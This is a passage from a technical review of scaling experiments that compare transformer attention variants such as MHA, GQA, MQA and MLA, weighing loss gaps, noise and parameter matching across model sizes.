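The group reports no repeated runs with different seeds, so the amount of noise in each gap is unknown. The agreement between sizes partly makes up for this. If noise alone had separated three equally good variants, they would have had a 1 in 216 chance of ranking in the same order at all four sizes. The real chance is somewhat higher, because the comparison relies on lines drawn between a few points.

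The order also stayed the same despite a large change in training length, from about 1,680 tokens per parameter for the smallest MHA model to 16 for the largest. Under Liu and Gore's formula, changing this ratio can make two variants swap places even if they have the same exponents. Training length had no such effect here, unless the effect of size cancelled it.

The model sizes span about two orders of magnitude, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, although Athiwaratkun and colleagues write of three. The comparison at equal parameter count extends only to 10.8 billion, where the MQA curve stops.

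The factor of 1.104 is an average along the curves, so it could also hide a trend. If MQA's handicap fell steadily from 16% at the smallest size to 5% at the largest, the average would still be about 1.10, but MQA would match MHA at around 125 billion parameters if the fall continued at the same rate. A handicap that rose from 5% to 16% would give the same average but no crossover. A developer who wants to go beyond 13 billion parameters therefore needs the handicap at each size rather than the average.

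Even a constant handicap would be harder to measure in the largest models. If the part of the loss that depends on model size falls with the cube root of the parameter count, as in Liu and Gore's formula, a fixed 10% handicap produces a loss gap at 13 billion parameters about a fifth as large as the gap at 125 million. The evidence for MHA's lead is therefore probably weakest for the largest models, unless noise shrinks as quickly as the gap.

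The variants also changed with model size, because MQA compresses the cache more in models with more heads. GQA's compression varied less, from threefold at the smallest size to fivefold or sixfold at the others. The stronger compression should hurt MQA more in the larger models. If it did, MQA's disadvantage at a fixed degree of compression may have shrunk as models grew, but this would not be visible in these experiments.

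MQA might match MHA at equal size if it trained for longer. Athiwaratkun and colleagues answer that they train their models to convergence or close to it, where more compute would change little. That is plausible for the smallest models but much less so for the 13B models, which train on 16 tokens per parameter, fewer than the roughly 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues found best for a fixed compute budget. At that size, MQA's handicap in parameters may not equal its handicap in training compute.

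### MLA against GQA and MHA below 1.5 billion parameters

In *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025) trained MLA and the older variants at 183 million, 433 million, 876 million and 1.471 billion parameters. Their models combine GPT-3's proportions with the architecture of Meta's later Llama 3. The smallest models were trained on 25 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and all the others on 50 billion, so the number of tokens per parameter fell from 137 for the smallest models to 34 for the largest.

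GQA-4 had four key-value heads in these models, and MLA's latent was four times as wide as one head, so MLA's cache was always a little over half the size of GQA-4's. In the largest models, each layer stored 8,192 bytes per token with MHA, 2,048 with GQA-4 and 1,152 with MLA.

Zadouri and colleagues also introduced two new variants, which they designed for faster generation:

- **Grouped-tied attention (GTA)** starts from GQA but caches one vector per group in place of a separate key and value. The whole vector serves as the value, and its first half also serves as half of the key. The other half of the key carries the rotary position information, and all groups share it. GTA-4 has four such groups and caches about half as much as GQA-4.
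- **Grouped latent attention (GLA)** splits MLA's latent vector in two. Half of the query heads build their keys and values from one part and half from the other. GLA-2 caches as much as MLA in total, but two processors can each store one part, whereas with MLA both would need the whole latent.

The table gives each variant's perplexity on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, from best to worst. The results for the largest size do not include MQA.

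| Size | Order, with perplexity |
|---|---|
| 183M | MLA 16.32, GLA-2 16.37, GQA-4 16.58, GTA-4 16.61, MHA 16.72, MQA 16.97 |
| 433M | GLA-2 12.46, MLA 12.56, GTA-4 12.79, GQA-4 12.92, MHA 12.98, MQA 13.07 |
| 876M | GTA-4 11.23, GLA-2 11.29, GQA-4 11.34, MLA 11.36, MQA 11.41, MHA 11.50 |
| 1.471B | GTA-4 10.13, GQA-4 10.20, GLA-2 10.22, MLA 10.26, MHA 10.31 |

The order changes at every step, but many of the differences are tiny. The next table shows the gaps in loss, calculated as differences in log perplexity. A positive number means that the variant named first predicts worse. An asterisk marks a gap of 0.010 or less, which a different random seed could plausibly produce.

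| Loss gap | 183M | 433M | 876M | 1.471B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA minus GQA-4 | −0.016 | −0.028 | +0.002* | +0.005* |
| MLA minus MHA | −0.024 | −0.033 | −0.012 | −0.005* |
| MHA minus GQA-4 | +0.008* | +0.004* | +0.014 | +0.011 |
| MQA minus MHA | +0.015 | +0.007* | −0.008* | – |
| GTA-4 minus GQA-4 | +0.002* | −0.011 | −0.010* | −0.007* |
| GLA-2 minus MLA | +0.003* | −0.008* | −0.006* | −0.004* |

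The threshold of 0.010 is a cautious guess. Zadouri and colleagues also trained a second version of GLA-2 that handles the compressed queries slightly differently, and at each of the three smaller sizes its final result was within about 0.002 of the first version's. If the noise is that small, some of the marked gaps are real differences.

Every change of sign in the table has a marked gap on at least one side, so none is an established crossover. MLA had a clear lead over GQA-4 at the two smaller sizes and no clear lead at the two larger ones, but even this trend is uncertain. A straight line fitted to the four gaps against the logarithm of model size rises by 0.029 for every tenfold increase in parameters. The standard error of that slope, estimated from the scatter around the line, is 0.019, which with only four points is far too large to rule out a flat line.

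If the trend is real, it conflicts with the hearsay from Raschka that MLA needs a large model. MLA did best here in the smallest models, so a small parameter count does not by itself stop it from beating GQA. But the rumoured threshold is near 100 billion parameters, and MLA could fall behind at one billion and recover at larger sizes.

### Other texts and tasks

The size at which the ranking reverses also depends on the test text. Zadouri and colleagues averaged perplexity over five datasets: FineWeb-Edu, Wikipedia, Cosmopedia, and two broad text collections, C4 and the Pile. On this average, MLA beat GQA-4 by about 5%, 6% and 1% at the three smaller sizes, then trailed by 0.6% at the largest. On FineWeb-Edu alone, MLA also fell behind, but one size earlier.

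The ranking of MHA and GQA-4 depends on the evaluation text. GQA-4 was ahead at every size on FineWeb-Edu, the kind of text the models had trained on. On the five-dataset average, MHA was slightly ahead at 183 and 433 million parameters and behind at the two larger sizes. A developer testing these eight models could therefore report either a stable ranking or a crossover.

MLA's scores on seven question-answering and reasoning tests also fell relative to GQA-4's as the models grew. Its average accuracy was 54.9% against GQA-4's 54.5% at 433 million parameters, 56.7% against 56.9% at 876 million, and 59.1% against 60.2% at 1.471 billion. These averages are a coarse measure, partly because one of the tests, MMLU, offers four answers to each question, and every model at 433 and 876 million parameters scored between 24% and 27% on it, about what guessing would achieve.

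Average test accuracy can also stay nearly the same when loss changes a lot. Meng and Pan converted a trained 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to a more heavily shared form of attention without retraining it. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 3.21 to 6.05, an increase of 0.63 in loss, but its average accuracy on eight tests barely changed, from 77.84% to 77.79%. A tie on such tests is therefore weak evidence that two attention variants predict text equally well.

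The width of MLA's shared rotary key could account for part of the reversal at 876 million parameters. At that size, the key was 32 numbers wide by default. When Zadouri and colleagues widened it to 48, MLA's average test score rose from 56.7% to 57.8%, which took it from below GQA-4 to the top of the table. The key's width can't explain the result at 1.471 billion parameters as easily, because the cache size there implies a rotary key of 64 numbers and MLA still trailed.

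### What the gaps are worth

We can convert these gaps into parameters using the drop in GQA-4's loss between model sizes. Its loss fell by 0.106 from 876 million to 1.471 billion parameters, with the same 50 billion tokens. At that rate, MLA's deficit of 0.005 at the largest size is equivalent to having about 3% fewer parameters, and MHA's deficit of 0.011 to about 5% fewer. MLA's cache was 44% smaller than GQA-4's, so a developer could reasonably choose MLA when memory is limited, even if the small deficit is real.

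GLA-2 had a lower loss than MLA at the three larger sizes, even though MLA is at least as expressive. An MLA model can copy any GLA-2 model by setting half of each up-projection to zero, so its best possible loss is no higher when the rest of the network is the same. The gaps are all small enough to be noise. If they are real, either GLA-2 is easier to train or the models differ in parameters elsewhere in the network.

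A poor allocation of parameters can change perplexity about as much as the choice of attention variant. Zadouri and colleagues replaced the full query and output matrices in GQA and GTA with smaller low-rank versions and used the freed parameters to add query heads, which raised perplexity by 0.1 to 0.2. The difference between MHA and GQA-4 on FineWeb-Edu was 0.06 to 0.16.

### A ladder for MLA with shared up-projections

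Meng and Pan trained models at six sizes to compare MLA with group-query latent attention (GQLA), a variant they introduced. GQLA keeps MLA's single latent vector, but all the query heads in a group share the matrices that rebuild keys and values from it. The same trained model can run either like MLA, with a small cache, or like GQA, with a larger cache that several processors can split.

GQLA is a special case of MLA, just as GQA is a special case of MHA, so MLA's best possible loss is no higher when the rest of the network is the same. The ladder of model sizes shows how large the difference is and how it changes with scale.

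The models were mixture-of-experts transformers, which have many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Each layer after the first had 256 experts, of which each token used eight, plus one that every token used. The latent had 512 dimensions, each head had 128 and the rotary key had 64. The models trained on multilingual text and code in sequences of 8,192 tokens, with the Muon optimiser. At each size, both variants had the same data, number of tokens, optimiser and learning-rate schedule.

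With eight query heads per group, GQLA's loss was 0.0184 higher than MLA's in the smallest model and 0.0041 higher in the largest. Meng and Pan also trained a version with four query heads per group at the four smaller sizes, and at the largest of these its loss was 0.0032 higher than MLA's. They fitted each variant's loss to a power law in training compute, with a separate loss floor for each variant, and found nearly equal exponents of 0.123 for MLA and 0.124 for GQLA with eight heads per group.

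The paper compares the models by training compute, with the largest run somewhere below 10²³ operations, so these gaps are not tied to stated parameter counts as they are in the other two ladders. Comparing by compute also makes GQLA look slightly better than comparing by tokens would. Its smaller up-projections need less arithmetic, so GQLA used somewhat less compute than MLA for the same number of tokens.

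GQLA caught up faster than a shared scaling law would allow. If both variants had the same floor and an exponent of 0.123, compute would have to increase 200,000-fold for the gap to shrink from 0.0184 to 0.0041. The largest run used less than 10²³ operations, so the smallest would have used less than 5 × 10¹⁷, which an H100 processor could perform in under ten minutes at peak speed. The runs almost certainly cover a much narrower range of compute.

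One possible reason the gap narrows is that larger models usually have more heads, and therefore more groups. If the smallest model had only eight query heads, eight heads per group would leave it with a single group, whose key and value together can use at most 256 of the latent's 512 dimensions. A model with sixteen or more heads would have at least two groups, enough to use the whole latent. GQLA's restriction would then loosen as the models grew, so the gap would narrow partly because the variant itself changed. The narrowing would slow once every model had enough groups.

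Noise is another possible explanation. Meng and Pan used one random seed and averaged the loss on training text over the last 100 training steps. They point out that this loss indicates how well the models fit their training data but doesn't measure quality on new text or on tasks. Averaging smooths out differences between batches, but it doesn't remove the effect of a particular random initialization. The 0.0041 gap in the largest model is small enough that a second seed might have reversed it.

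The fitted exponents are even weaker evidence. Each curve has three free parameters. The curves for MLA and for GQLA with eight heads per group pass close to six points each, but six points are too few to test the formula well. GQLA with four heads per group has only four points. Meng and Pan give no uncertainty ranges and describe the curves beyond their largest runs as extrapolation. They also caution that the result for eight heads per group does not establish the quality of the converted DeepSeek model, which has sixteen heads per group.

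This ladder does not rank MLA against ordinary GQA, because GQLA's groups all draw their keys and values from one 512-number latent, whereas a GQA model computes each group's keys and values directly from the token's full vector. The result is still useful to a developer who has already chosen a latent cache, because sharing the up-projections among eight heads raised loss by at most 0.02 within this range.

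### Opposite orders at the same sizes

Both experiments that include MHA also include GQA with four key-value heads. Athiwaratkun and colleagues trained models with 125 million, 672 million and 2.8 billion parameters and found that GQA performed worse than MHA at equal parameter count. Zadouri and colleagues trained models with 183 million to 1.471 billion parameters and found that GQA performed better than MHA on held-out text of the kind they trained on. These size ranges overlap, so model size cannot explain the disagreement.

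MQA's position relative to MHA also differs with the training data. In the models trained on code, MQA trailed MHA at every size. In the models trained on web text, it trailed by 0.015 at 183 million parameters and led by 0.008 at 876 million, although the lead is small enough to be noise.

The two experiments differ in training data (code in one, educational web pages in the other), in the architecture around the attention layers, and in the amount of training. The smallest code models saw twelve times as many tokens per parameter as the smallest web-text models. By the nesting argument, GQA-4's advantage must come either from parameters placed elsewhere in the network or from training that fell further short of the best weights with MHA than with GQA-4. Neither cause is a fixed property of the attention variant.

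A scaling ladder can show which attention variant performs better and, with enough sizes, how the gap changes with scale, but only for the recipe and size range tested. MHA, GQA and MQA stayed in the same order from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, which is good evidence that their ranking can hold over a hundredfold increase in size. A developer using a different recipe can't infer from this which variant will be ahead.

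Extrapolating to larger models is just as risky, even with the recipe unchanged. In the web-text models, MLA's lead over MHA fell from 0.033 to 0.012 to 0.005 over the three larger sizes. If the lead kept falling along a straight line through the last two values, plotted against the logarithm of size, MHA would overtake MLA at about 2.2 billion parameters. But a curve that flattens as it approaches zero would fit all three values without ever reaching zero. Researchers would have to train both variants well above 2 billion parameters to tell which is right, probably with several seeds, because the gap at 1.471 billion is already close to the noise.

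## Comparisons made at one large size

DeepSeek adopted MLA after comparing it with other attention variants at one or two model sizes, and most later work also tests only one or two sizes. Such a comparison takes less compute than a scaling ladder, so researchers can test more variants or train for longer, but it can't show a trend across sizes. Several comparisons at different sizes could together replace a ladder if their results matched where their sizes overlap. So far the results don't match, particularly on whether MLA beats MHA.

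### DeepSeek-V2

An appendix to DeepSeek's 2024 report on DeepSeek-V2 contains two separate sets of comparisons. The first compares MHA, GQA and MQA in dense models of about 7 billion parameters, where every token passes through all the parameters. The second compares MLA with MHA in two mixture-of-experts models, one small and one large. According to Raschka's summary, GQA did worse than MHA, while MLA held up much better and could even slightly outperform MHA.

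These results support MLA over GQA only indirectly, because each was compared with MHA and not with the other. The inference assumes that GQA would trail MHA by a similar amount in dense and mixture-of-experts models, which neither set of comparisons tests. That gap varies between training set-ups, and GQA-4 beat MHA at every size in the web-text models that Zadouri and colleagues trained.

Jianlin Su (2025), in *The Road to Transformer Upgrades*, questions the comparison with MHA as well. Su suspects that MLA did better because the MHA models' heads were only 128 numbers wide. An MLA head compares 192 numbers, 128 from the latent and 64 from the rotary key.

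### Eleven variants at 2.9 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues compared MLA and GQA directly, along with nine other variants. They trained each model on 98.3 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, about 34 tokens per parameter. The MHA model had 24 layers, a width of 3,072 and 24 heads. They adjusted the width of the feed-forward layers in the other models so that all eleven had about 2.87 billion parameters.

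Some of the variants are newer designs:

- **Multi-matrix factorization attention (MFA)** comes from Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-matrix Factorization Attention*. Like MQA, it has one shared key head and one shared value head, but its heads are wider. It saves parameters by splitting the query matrices into smaller factors.
- **Tensor product attention (TPA)** comes from *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025). It builds the keys of all heads by mixing a few shared vectors, with mixing weights that depend on the token, and does the same for the values.
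- **Multi-head low-rank attention (MLRA)** is the group's own design. MLRA-4 splits MLA's latent into four parts. Each head runs attention on every part separately and adds up the four outputs. MLRA-2 is similar, but each head uses only two of the parts.
- **GLA-4** divides the latent among four groups of heads, where GLA-2 has two groups.

The table ranks the models by average perplexity over seven collections of text. The cache column shows how many numbers each layer stores per token.

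| Variant | Cache | Average perplexity | FineWeb-Edu perplexity | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLRA-4 | 576 | 13.672 | 9.193 | 58.84% |
| MLA | 576 | 13.727 | 9.284 | 58.75% |
| GLA-2 | 576 | 13.779 | 9.249 | 58.30% |
| MLRA-2 | 576 | 13.804 | 9.242 | 58.68% |
| GLA-4 | 576 | 13.815 | 9.307 | 58.19% |
| MHA | 6,144 | 13.860 | 9.434 | 57.81% |
| GTA | 832 | 13.972 | 9.346 | 57.80% |
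| TPA | 608 | 13.985 | 9.333 | 57.87% |
| GQA-6 | 1,536 | 14.139 | 9.427 | 57.89% |
| MQA | 256 | 14.306 | 9.533 | 57.55% |
| MFA | 512 | 14.315 | 9.506 | 58.53% |

MLA beat GQA on all seven collections, even though GQA's cache was 2.7 times as large. On FineWeb-Edu, the kind of text the models had trained on, MLA's loss was 0.015 lower than GQA's and 0.016 lower than MHA's.

The gap is wider on the average over seven texts, where GQA's perplexity is 3% higher than MLA's, but this average is less reliable. Most of this gap comes from the Pile, Cosmopedia and Wikipedia. When Liu and colleagues changed only the starting values of some weight matrices, GQA's perplexity rose by 2.5% on Wikipedia and fell by 1.5% on FineWeb-Edu. MLA stayed ahead of GQA with either set of starting values, and also without the variance correction that they had applied to it.

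The order of MHA and GQA again depends on the test text. Their losses differ by less than 0.001 on FineWeb-Edu, but MHA is 2% better on average across the test texts. Test accuracy separates the eleven variants poorly, since all are within 1.3 percentage points of one another. MFA has the worst average perplexity but the fourth-best accuracy.

Gating, a separate design choice, also reduced the gap between MLA and GQA. Liu and colleagues retrained five of the variants with a gate, a learned factor between zero and one that scales each number in the attention output. They narrowed the feed-forward layers to compensate for the extra parameters. Perplexity fell for all five, most of all for GQA. Its average dropped to 13.806 and MLA's to 13.642, which cut MLA's lead from 3% to 1.2%. A developer who plans to use gating would therefore overestimate MLA's benefit by relying on the ungated models.

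The group also tested whether MLRA does well simply because it computes more attention patterns per layer. They doubled the query heads of GQA, MLA and GLA-2 from 24 to 48, kept the cache the same size and narrowed the feed-forward layers to hold the parameter count constant. Average perplexity rose in all three cases, from 14.139 to 14.213 for GQA, from 13.727 to 13.836 for MLA and from 13.779 to 13.851 for GLA-2. At this size, the parameters were more useful in the feed-forward layers than in additional heads.

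### Other groups rank MLA below MHA

Hu and colleagues found, in contrast, that MHA outperformed MLA in dense models with about 1 billion parameters. They trained on 20 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code, and also matched parameter counts by adjusting the feed-forward layers. MHA reached a perplexity of 6.41, MLA 6.48 and MFA 6.35. MLA reached 6.48 only with DeepSeek's initialisation. With the group's usual initialisation, its perplexity was 6.73.

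These gaps are small but probably not noise. In the group's preliminary tests, the standard deviation of perplexity across repeated runs was below 0.005, or less than 0.001 in loss. MLA was worse than MHA by 0.07 in perplexity, or 0.011 in loss. The group fixed the random seed for sampling the training data, so the estimate may leave out the effect of training on different text, and the true noise may be somewhat larger.

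*Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* also reports that MLA generally learned more slowly than MHA, MQA and GQA and finished with a higher loss. The experiments included models with 353 million, 773 million and 1.5 billion parameters, all trained on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. At 773 million parameters, MLA nevertheless had the highest average test accuracy of the four, at 53.32% compared with 52.52% for MHA and 52.30% for GQA.

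Model size can't explain this result, because Zadouri and colleagues' MLA models had a lower loss than MHA at both 876 million and 1.471 billion parameters. Those models were also trained on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. One difference between the studies is how they matched parameter counts. In the tensor product experiments, the researchers adjusted the number of heads until each variant's attention layers had as many parameters as those of MHA, while Zadouri and colleagues adjusted the feed-forward layers. The head-doubling test at 2.9 billion parameters suggests that extra heads are the worse use of parameters, so the matching method could plausibly change a close ranking. Differences in tuning could too.

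MFA's rank is just as inconsistent. Its loss was 0.009 lower than MHA's in Hu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models, but 0.008 higher on FineWeb-Edu at 2.9 billion parameters. A larger experiment by Hu and colleagues gives reason to doubt that MFA gets worse with scale. They trained mixture-of-experts models on a trillion tokens, with 6.9 billion parameters in total and 1.2 billion used per token. MFA averaged 49.9% on twelve tests and MHA 49.0%, although MFA's cache was one eighth the size. In shorter runs with 1.0 to 6.9 billion parameters, the two had similar losses throughout.

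New variants tend to rank first in their inventors' experiments. MFA and MLRA-4 had the lowest perplexity when their inventors tested them, and TPA or a simpler version of it usually did too. GTA or GLA had the lowest perplexity on FineWeb-Edu at every size but the smallest in the experiments of Zadouri and colleagues, who introduced both. The new variants may simply be better, but their inventors also know them best and probably tune them most carefully. The inventors' rankings of older variants are more trustworthy because none of those is their own, though MLA can still rank too low if a group doesn't know how to train it well.

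### Which part of MLA helps

MLA differs from GQA in several ways at once, so a win for MLA doesn't show that compressing keys and values into a latent vector is what helps. Su tested three other explanations:

1. MLA's heads are wider than the usual 128 numbers.
2. MLA applies rotary embedding to only part of each query and key.
3. The same cached numbers serve as both keys and values, which leaves room in the cache for wider heads or more groups.

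The dense models had 12 layers, a width of 2,048 and, in the main comparison, 16 query heads. They were trained on 16 billion tokens. Only the attention layers were changed between models, so the parameter counts differ.

| Variant | Head width | Parameters | Cache | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-2 | 128 | 842M | 512 | 2.750 |
| GQA-2 | 192 | 899M | 768 | 2.729 |
| MHA | 128 | 931M | 4,096 | 2.721 |
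| MLA | 128 + 64 | 894M | 576 | 2.721 |
| MQA | 256 | 943M | 512 | 2.720 |
| MQA, partly rotary | 192 + 64 | 943M | 512 | 2.711 |
| GQA-2, partly rotary, keys shared with values | 192 + 64 | 943M | 512 | 2.708 |
| MLA, wider heads | 192 + 64 | 989M | 576 | 2.705 |

An MQA model with one 256-wide key head matched MLA without any latent vector. Su concluded that widening the heads brings the largest gain, but his later runs at equal parameter count weaken that conclusion. When he narrowed the feed-forward layers of the wide MQA model to cut it to 843 million parameters, its loss rose to 2.747, only 0.003 below GQA-2's. Nearly all of its original 0.030 advantage came from the 101 million extra parameters.

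Adding about 100 million parameters lowered the loss by 0.027, which also gives a rough way to adjust the other results. At that rate, MLA's 52 million additional parameters account for about half of its lead over GQA-2. The remaining 0.015 or so is the fairest available estimate of MLA's advantage at nearly equal cache size. Doubling the heads of GQA-2 added about 100 million parameters and lowered its loss to 2.723, so it helped about as much as putting those parameters in the feed-forward layers. This is close to Liu and colleagues' finding that extra heads were a slightly worse use of a fixed number of parameters.

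The wide heads did help when Su saved parameters elsewhere. He replaced the query and output matrices of the 256-wide MQA model with low-rank versions, which reduced it to 842 million parameters, and its loss was 2.726. MFA similarly factorises the query matrices to offset the parameters that wide heads add.

The evidence for partial rotary embedding is cleaner. Rotating only 64 of the 256 numbers in each query and key lowered the loss from 2.720 to 2.711 without changing the parameter count or the cache. Partial rotation could help explain why MLA beats MHA at 2.9 billion parameters, although MLA's wider feed-forward layers or the training could also be the cause.

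Sharing keys with values seems useful mainly because it saves memory. In Su's experiments, it made room for a second group in the same cache and lowered the loss by another 0.003, which is too little to trust without repeated runs. The sharing model was also well behind the partly rotary MQA model early in training and only caught up towards the end. Hu and colleagues reused MFA's keys as values without using the saved memory elsewhere, and perplexity rose from 6.35 to 6.55. A learned adjustment to the values reduced that to 6.45.

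Hu and colleagues also tested the latent vector more directly by changing only the keys or only the values and keeping the other multi-head. With keys compressed as in MLA, perplexity was 6.36, compared with 6.34 for a single shared key head. With compressed values, it was 6.60, compared with 6.33 for a single shared value head, even though the compressed values took up twice as much cache. The poor result for compressed values may reflect the same sensitivity to initialisation that hurt the full MLA model, but neither test shows a benefit from the latent vector.

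Another of Su's runs provides the best evidence that a model doesn't need the latent. He combined shared keys and values, partial rotary embedding and low-rank query and output matrices in a GQA-2 model with 842 million parameters. Its loss was 2.708 with a cache of 512 numbers, so it beat MLA with fewer parameters and less memory. This model also rotates part of the values and reverses the rotation afterwards, which may contribute to the gain.

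MLA may still be a good choice despite these results. In a second post, *Transformer Upgrade Path* (2025), Su judged that it is probably the best full-attention variant at equal training and inference costs. But the label "MLA" is too coarse for predicting what happens at larger sizes, because a ranking of MLA over GQA could change if a developer gave GQA wider heads and partial rotary embedding.

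### Does MLA need a large model?

In *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, Raschka repeats his colleagues' claim that GQA is better, or at least easier to tune, below about 100 billion parameters. The controlled comparisons don't support a threshold that high. In the table below, a negative gap means MLA predicted better.

| Experiment | Size | Loss gap, MLA minus MHA | Loss gap, MLA minus GQA |
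|---|---|---|---|
| Su | about 0.9B | 0.000 | −0.029 |
| Hu and colleagues | about 1B | +0.011 | – |
| Zadouri and colleagues | 1.471B | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* | up to 1.5B | MLA generally worse | MLA generally worse |
| Liu and colleagues | 2.9B | −0.016 | −0.015 |

The result at 2.9 billion parameters is the strongest evidence against the claim, because it comes from the largest models and the longest training in the table. If run-to-run noise there is as small as Hu and colleagues measured, a gap of 0.015 is clearly real. The result shows that MLA can beat GQA in a model far smaller than 100 billion parameters. MLA also beats MHA at this size, although a straight line fitted to Zadouri and colleagues' results predicts a crossover near 2.2 billion parameters. This doesn't prove that MLA's lead over MHA grows again, because the two groups used different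 recipes.

The evidence better supports the other half of the claim, that GQA is easier to tune. In Hu and colleagues' models, changing the initialisation moved MLA's perplexity by 0.25 but MHA's by only 0.03. A team that used its usual settings to train a small MLA model could easily conclude that MLA doesn't work at that size. Raschka reports from his own experience that GQA needs less tuning.

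Developers' choices are weaker evidence because they depend on more than prediction quality. The Indian company Sarvam used GQA in its 30-billion-parameter model and MLA in its 105-billion-parameter model, which Raschka takes as a sign that MLA is an upgrade for larger models. Sarvam says it used MLA to further reduce memory use for long texts.

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to supporting the claim. Its developers tried dense MLA models that had to run as fast as a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100. MLA allowed about 5.5 billion parameters at that speed, but they found the quality gain too small to justify the more complex training, and they considered the supported latent size too large for a model of that scale. By contrast, *Youtu-LLM* (2025) uses MLA in a dense model with only 1.96 billion parameters, partly because its developers expected MLA to be more expressive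 than GQA.

Mellum2's criticism of the latent suggests that MLA could be more useful in large models even if its loss gap never changes sign. Youtu-LLM uses the same 512-number latent as DeepSeek-V3, a model hundreds of times larger. In a model with 16 query heads, GQA-4 caches 1,024 numbers per layer and MLA caches 576, or 44% fewer. In a model with 128 query heads, GQA with the same proportion of key-value heads caches 8,192, so MLA caches 93% fewer. MLA's cache is still 72% smaller than that of GQA-8. However, the fixed latent also compresses more as models grow. It is a quarter of the model's width at 2,048 but only a fourteenth at DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168, which could raise MLA's loss in very large models.

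It is also unclear which parameters count towards the claim's 100 billion. Hu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter dense model and 6.9-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model both have a width of 2,048 and, with MHA, 16 heads, so their attention layers are the same size. Adding experts can take a model past 100 billion parameters without changing its attention. If there is a threshold, it more likely depends on width, head count or training compute than on total parameters.

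To settle the question, researchers would have to train MLA and GQA at several widths, from a few billion parameters to beyond the supposed threshold, with total parameters and cache size matched. At each width they would need to tune the variants separately and repeat the closest comparisons with new seeds. If tuned GQA wins in the smaller models and tuned MLA wins in the larger ones, the claim is right. If MLA wins everywhere after tuning but loses with default settings in small models, the colleagues have noticed a difference in how hard the variants are to train. Running the series once with a fixed 512-number latent and once with a latent that grows with the model would also show whether any crossover comes from scale or from the changing degree of compression.

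## Scaling experiments on designs that differ more from standard attention

None of the experiments described so far establishes a crossover between any two of MHA, GQA, MQA and MLA, which differ only in their keys and values. In experiments on designs that differ much more from the standard transformer, performance gaps can grow quickly with scale or reverse. These experiments don't rank the four variants, but they help show which kinds of change make small experiments misleading.

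### Ten architectures under one recipe

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models from ten architectures, with about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The models were encoder-decoders, in which one network processes the input and another generates the output, whereas most current language models use a single network for both. The researchers trained every model for about 524,000 steps on C4 with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule, then trained each one further on three sets of language-understanding tests, including SuperGLUE.

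Five of the designs show how differently a gap can behave:

- **The Evolved Transformer**, which an automated search produced, combines attention with convolutions.
- **Lightweight convolution** mixes nearby tokens with small learned filters.
- **Performer** replaces softmax attention with a calculation whose cost grows only in proportion to the length of the text.
- **Funnel Transformer** shortens the sequence as it passes through the encoder and keeps a standard decoder.
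- **MLP-Mixer** mixes tokens with learned weights that don't depend on their content, here only in the encoder.

The table gives each design's loss minus that of the standard transformer, calculated from the published log-perplexities. A positive number means the standard transformer predicts better. The column headings are the standard model's parameter counts.

| Design | 16M | 60M | 223M | 738M | 2.9B |
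|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| Lightweight convolution | +0.03 | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.26 |
| Performer | +0.41 | +0.42 | +0.48 | +0.55 | – |
| Funnel Transformer | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| MLP-Mixer | – | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.12 |

Only the Evolved Transformer changes places with the standard transformer, and it does so in both loss and SuperGLUE score. On SuperGLUE, it leads by 66.2 to 65.3 at the 60M size and trails by 70.5 to 74.0 at the next. But the models in each column don't have equal parameter counts. Where the Evolved Transformer leads on SuperGLUE, it has 79 million parameters and the standard model has 60 million. Where it leads in loss, it has 19 million and the standard model has 16 million. Judging by how fast the standard transformer improved between sizes, the extra parameters alone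 would be worth about 1.8 points on SuperGLUE and about 0.06 in loss, more than the Evolved Transformer's lead in each case. Matching the models by compute instead gives smaller corrections, but these also cancel the leads. The change in ranking is therefore probably a result of how the models were matched.

The convolution result is harder to explain away. At 16 million parameters the gap was 0.03, which a developer might have called a tie. At the largest size it was 0.26, and the convolutional model's smaller parameter count (2.3 billion against 2.9 billion) accounts for only about 0.02 of that. Performer never looked competitive, but it too fell further behind. From the 223M to the 738M size, its loss dropped by 2.7%, while the standard transformer's dropped by 8.4%.

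The set-up may explain part of this. The shared recipe closely follows the one for T5, a standard transformer, so it could suit the other designs less well. The encoder-decoder layout also matters. Tay and colleagues point out that SuperGLUE often requires the encoder to relate two parts of the input to each other, which convolutions are poorly equipped to do.

Funnel Transformer and MLP-Mixer, the only two designs in the table that changed just the encoder, had a roughly constant loss gap to the standard model. Keeping attention in the decoder may be the reason. MLP-Mixer still fell further behind on SuperGLUE, trailing by 10 points at 60M parameters and by 23 points at 2.9 billion.

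### How far an advantage can grow

The LSTM differs from a transformer even more, because it keeps everything it has read in a fixed-size memory. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the transformer's growing compute advantage over the LSTM to larger amounts of compute. They estimate an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023, they estimate that moving from LSTMs to an early style of transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352.

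Those are long extrapolations from models of at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would greatly change the multiplier, so the ranking of the two designs is more trustworthy than the size of the gap. Someone comparing them with a small budget would have picked the right one but badly underestimated its advantage. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms could do worse in small models and better in large ones, in which case small experiments would lead developers to discard them.

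Their work also describes an efficiency gap that grows with compute without any difference in exponents between architectures. Early scaling research recommended spending additional compute mostly on larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing model size and training data equally. Under Hoffmann's law, the two policies are about equally efficient over the range that the early research tested, but their efficiency diverges beyond it and differs by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. A ladder's rule for choosing the number of training tokens can therefore waste a lot of compute on the largest models even if it does no harm on the smaller ones.

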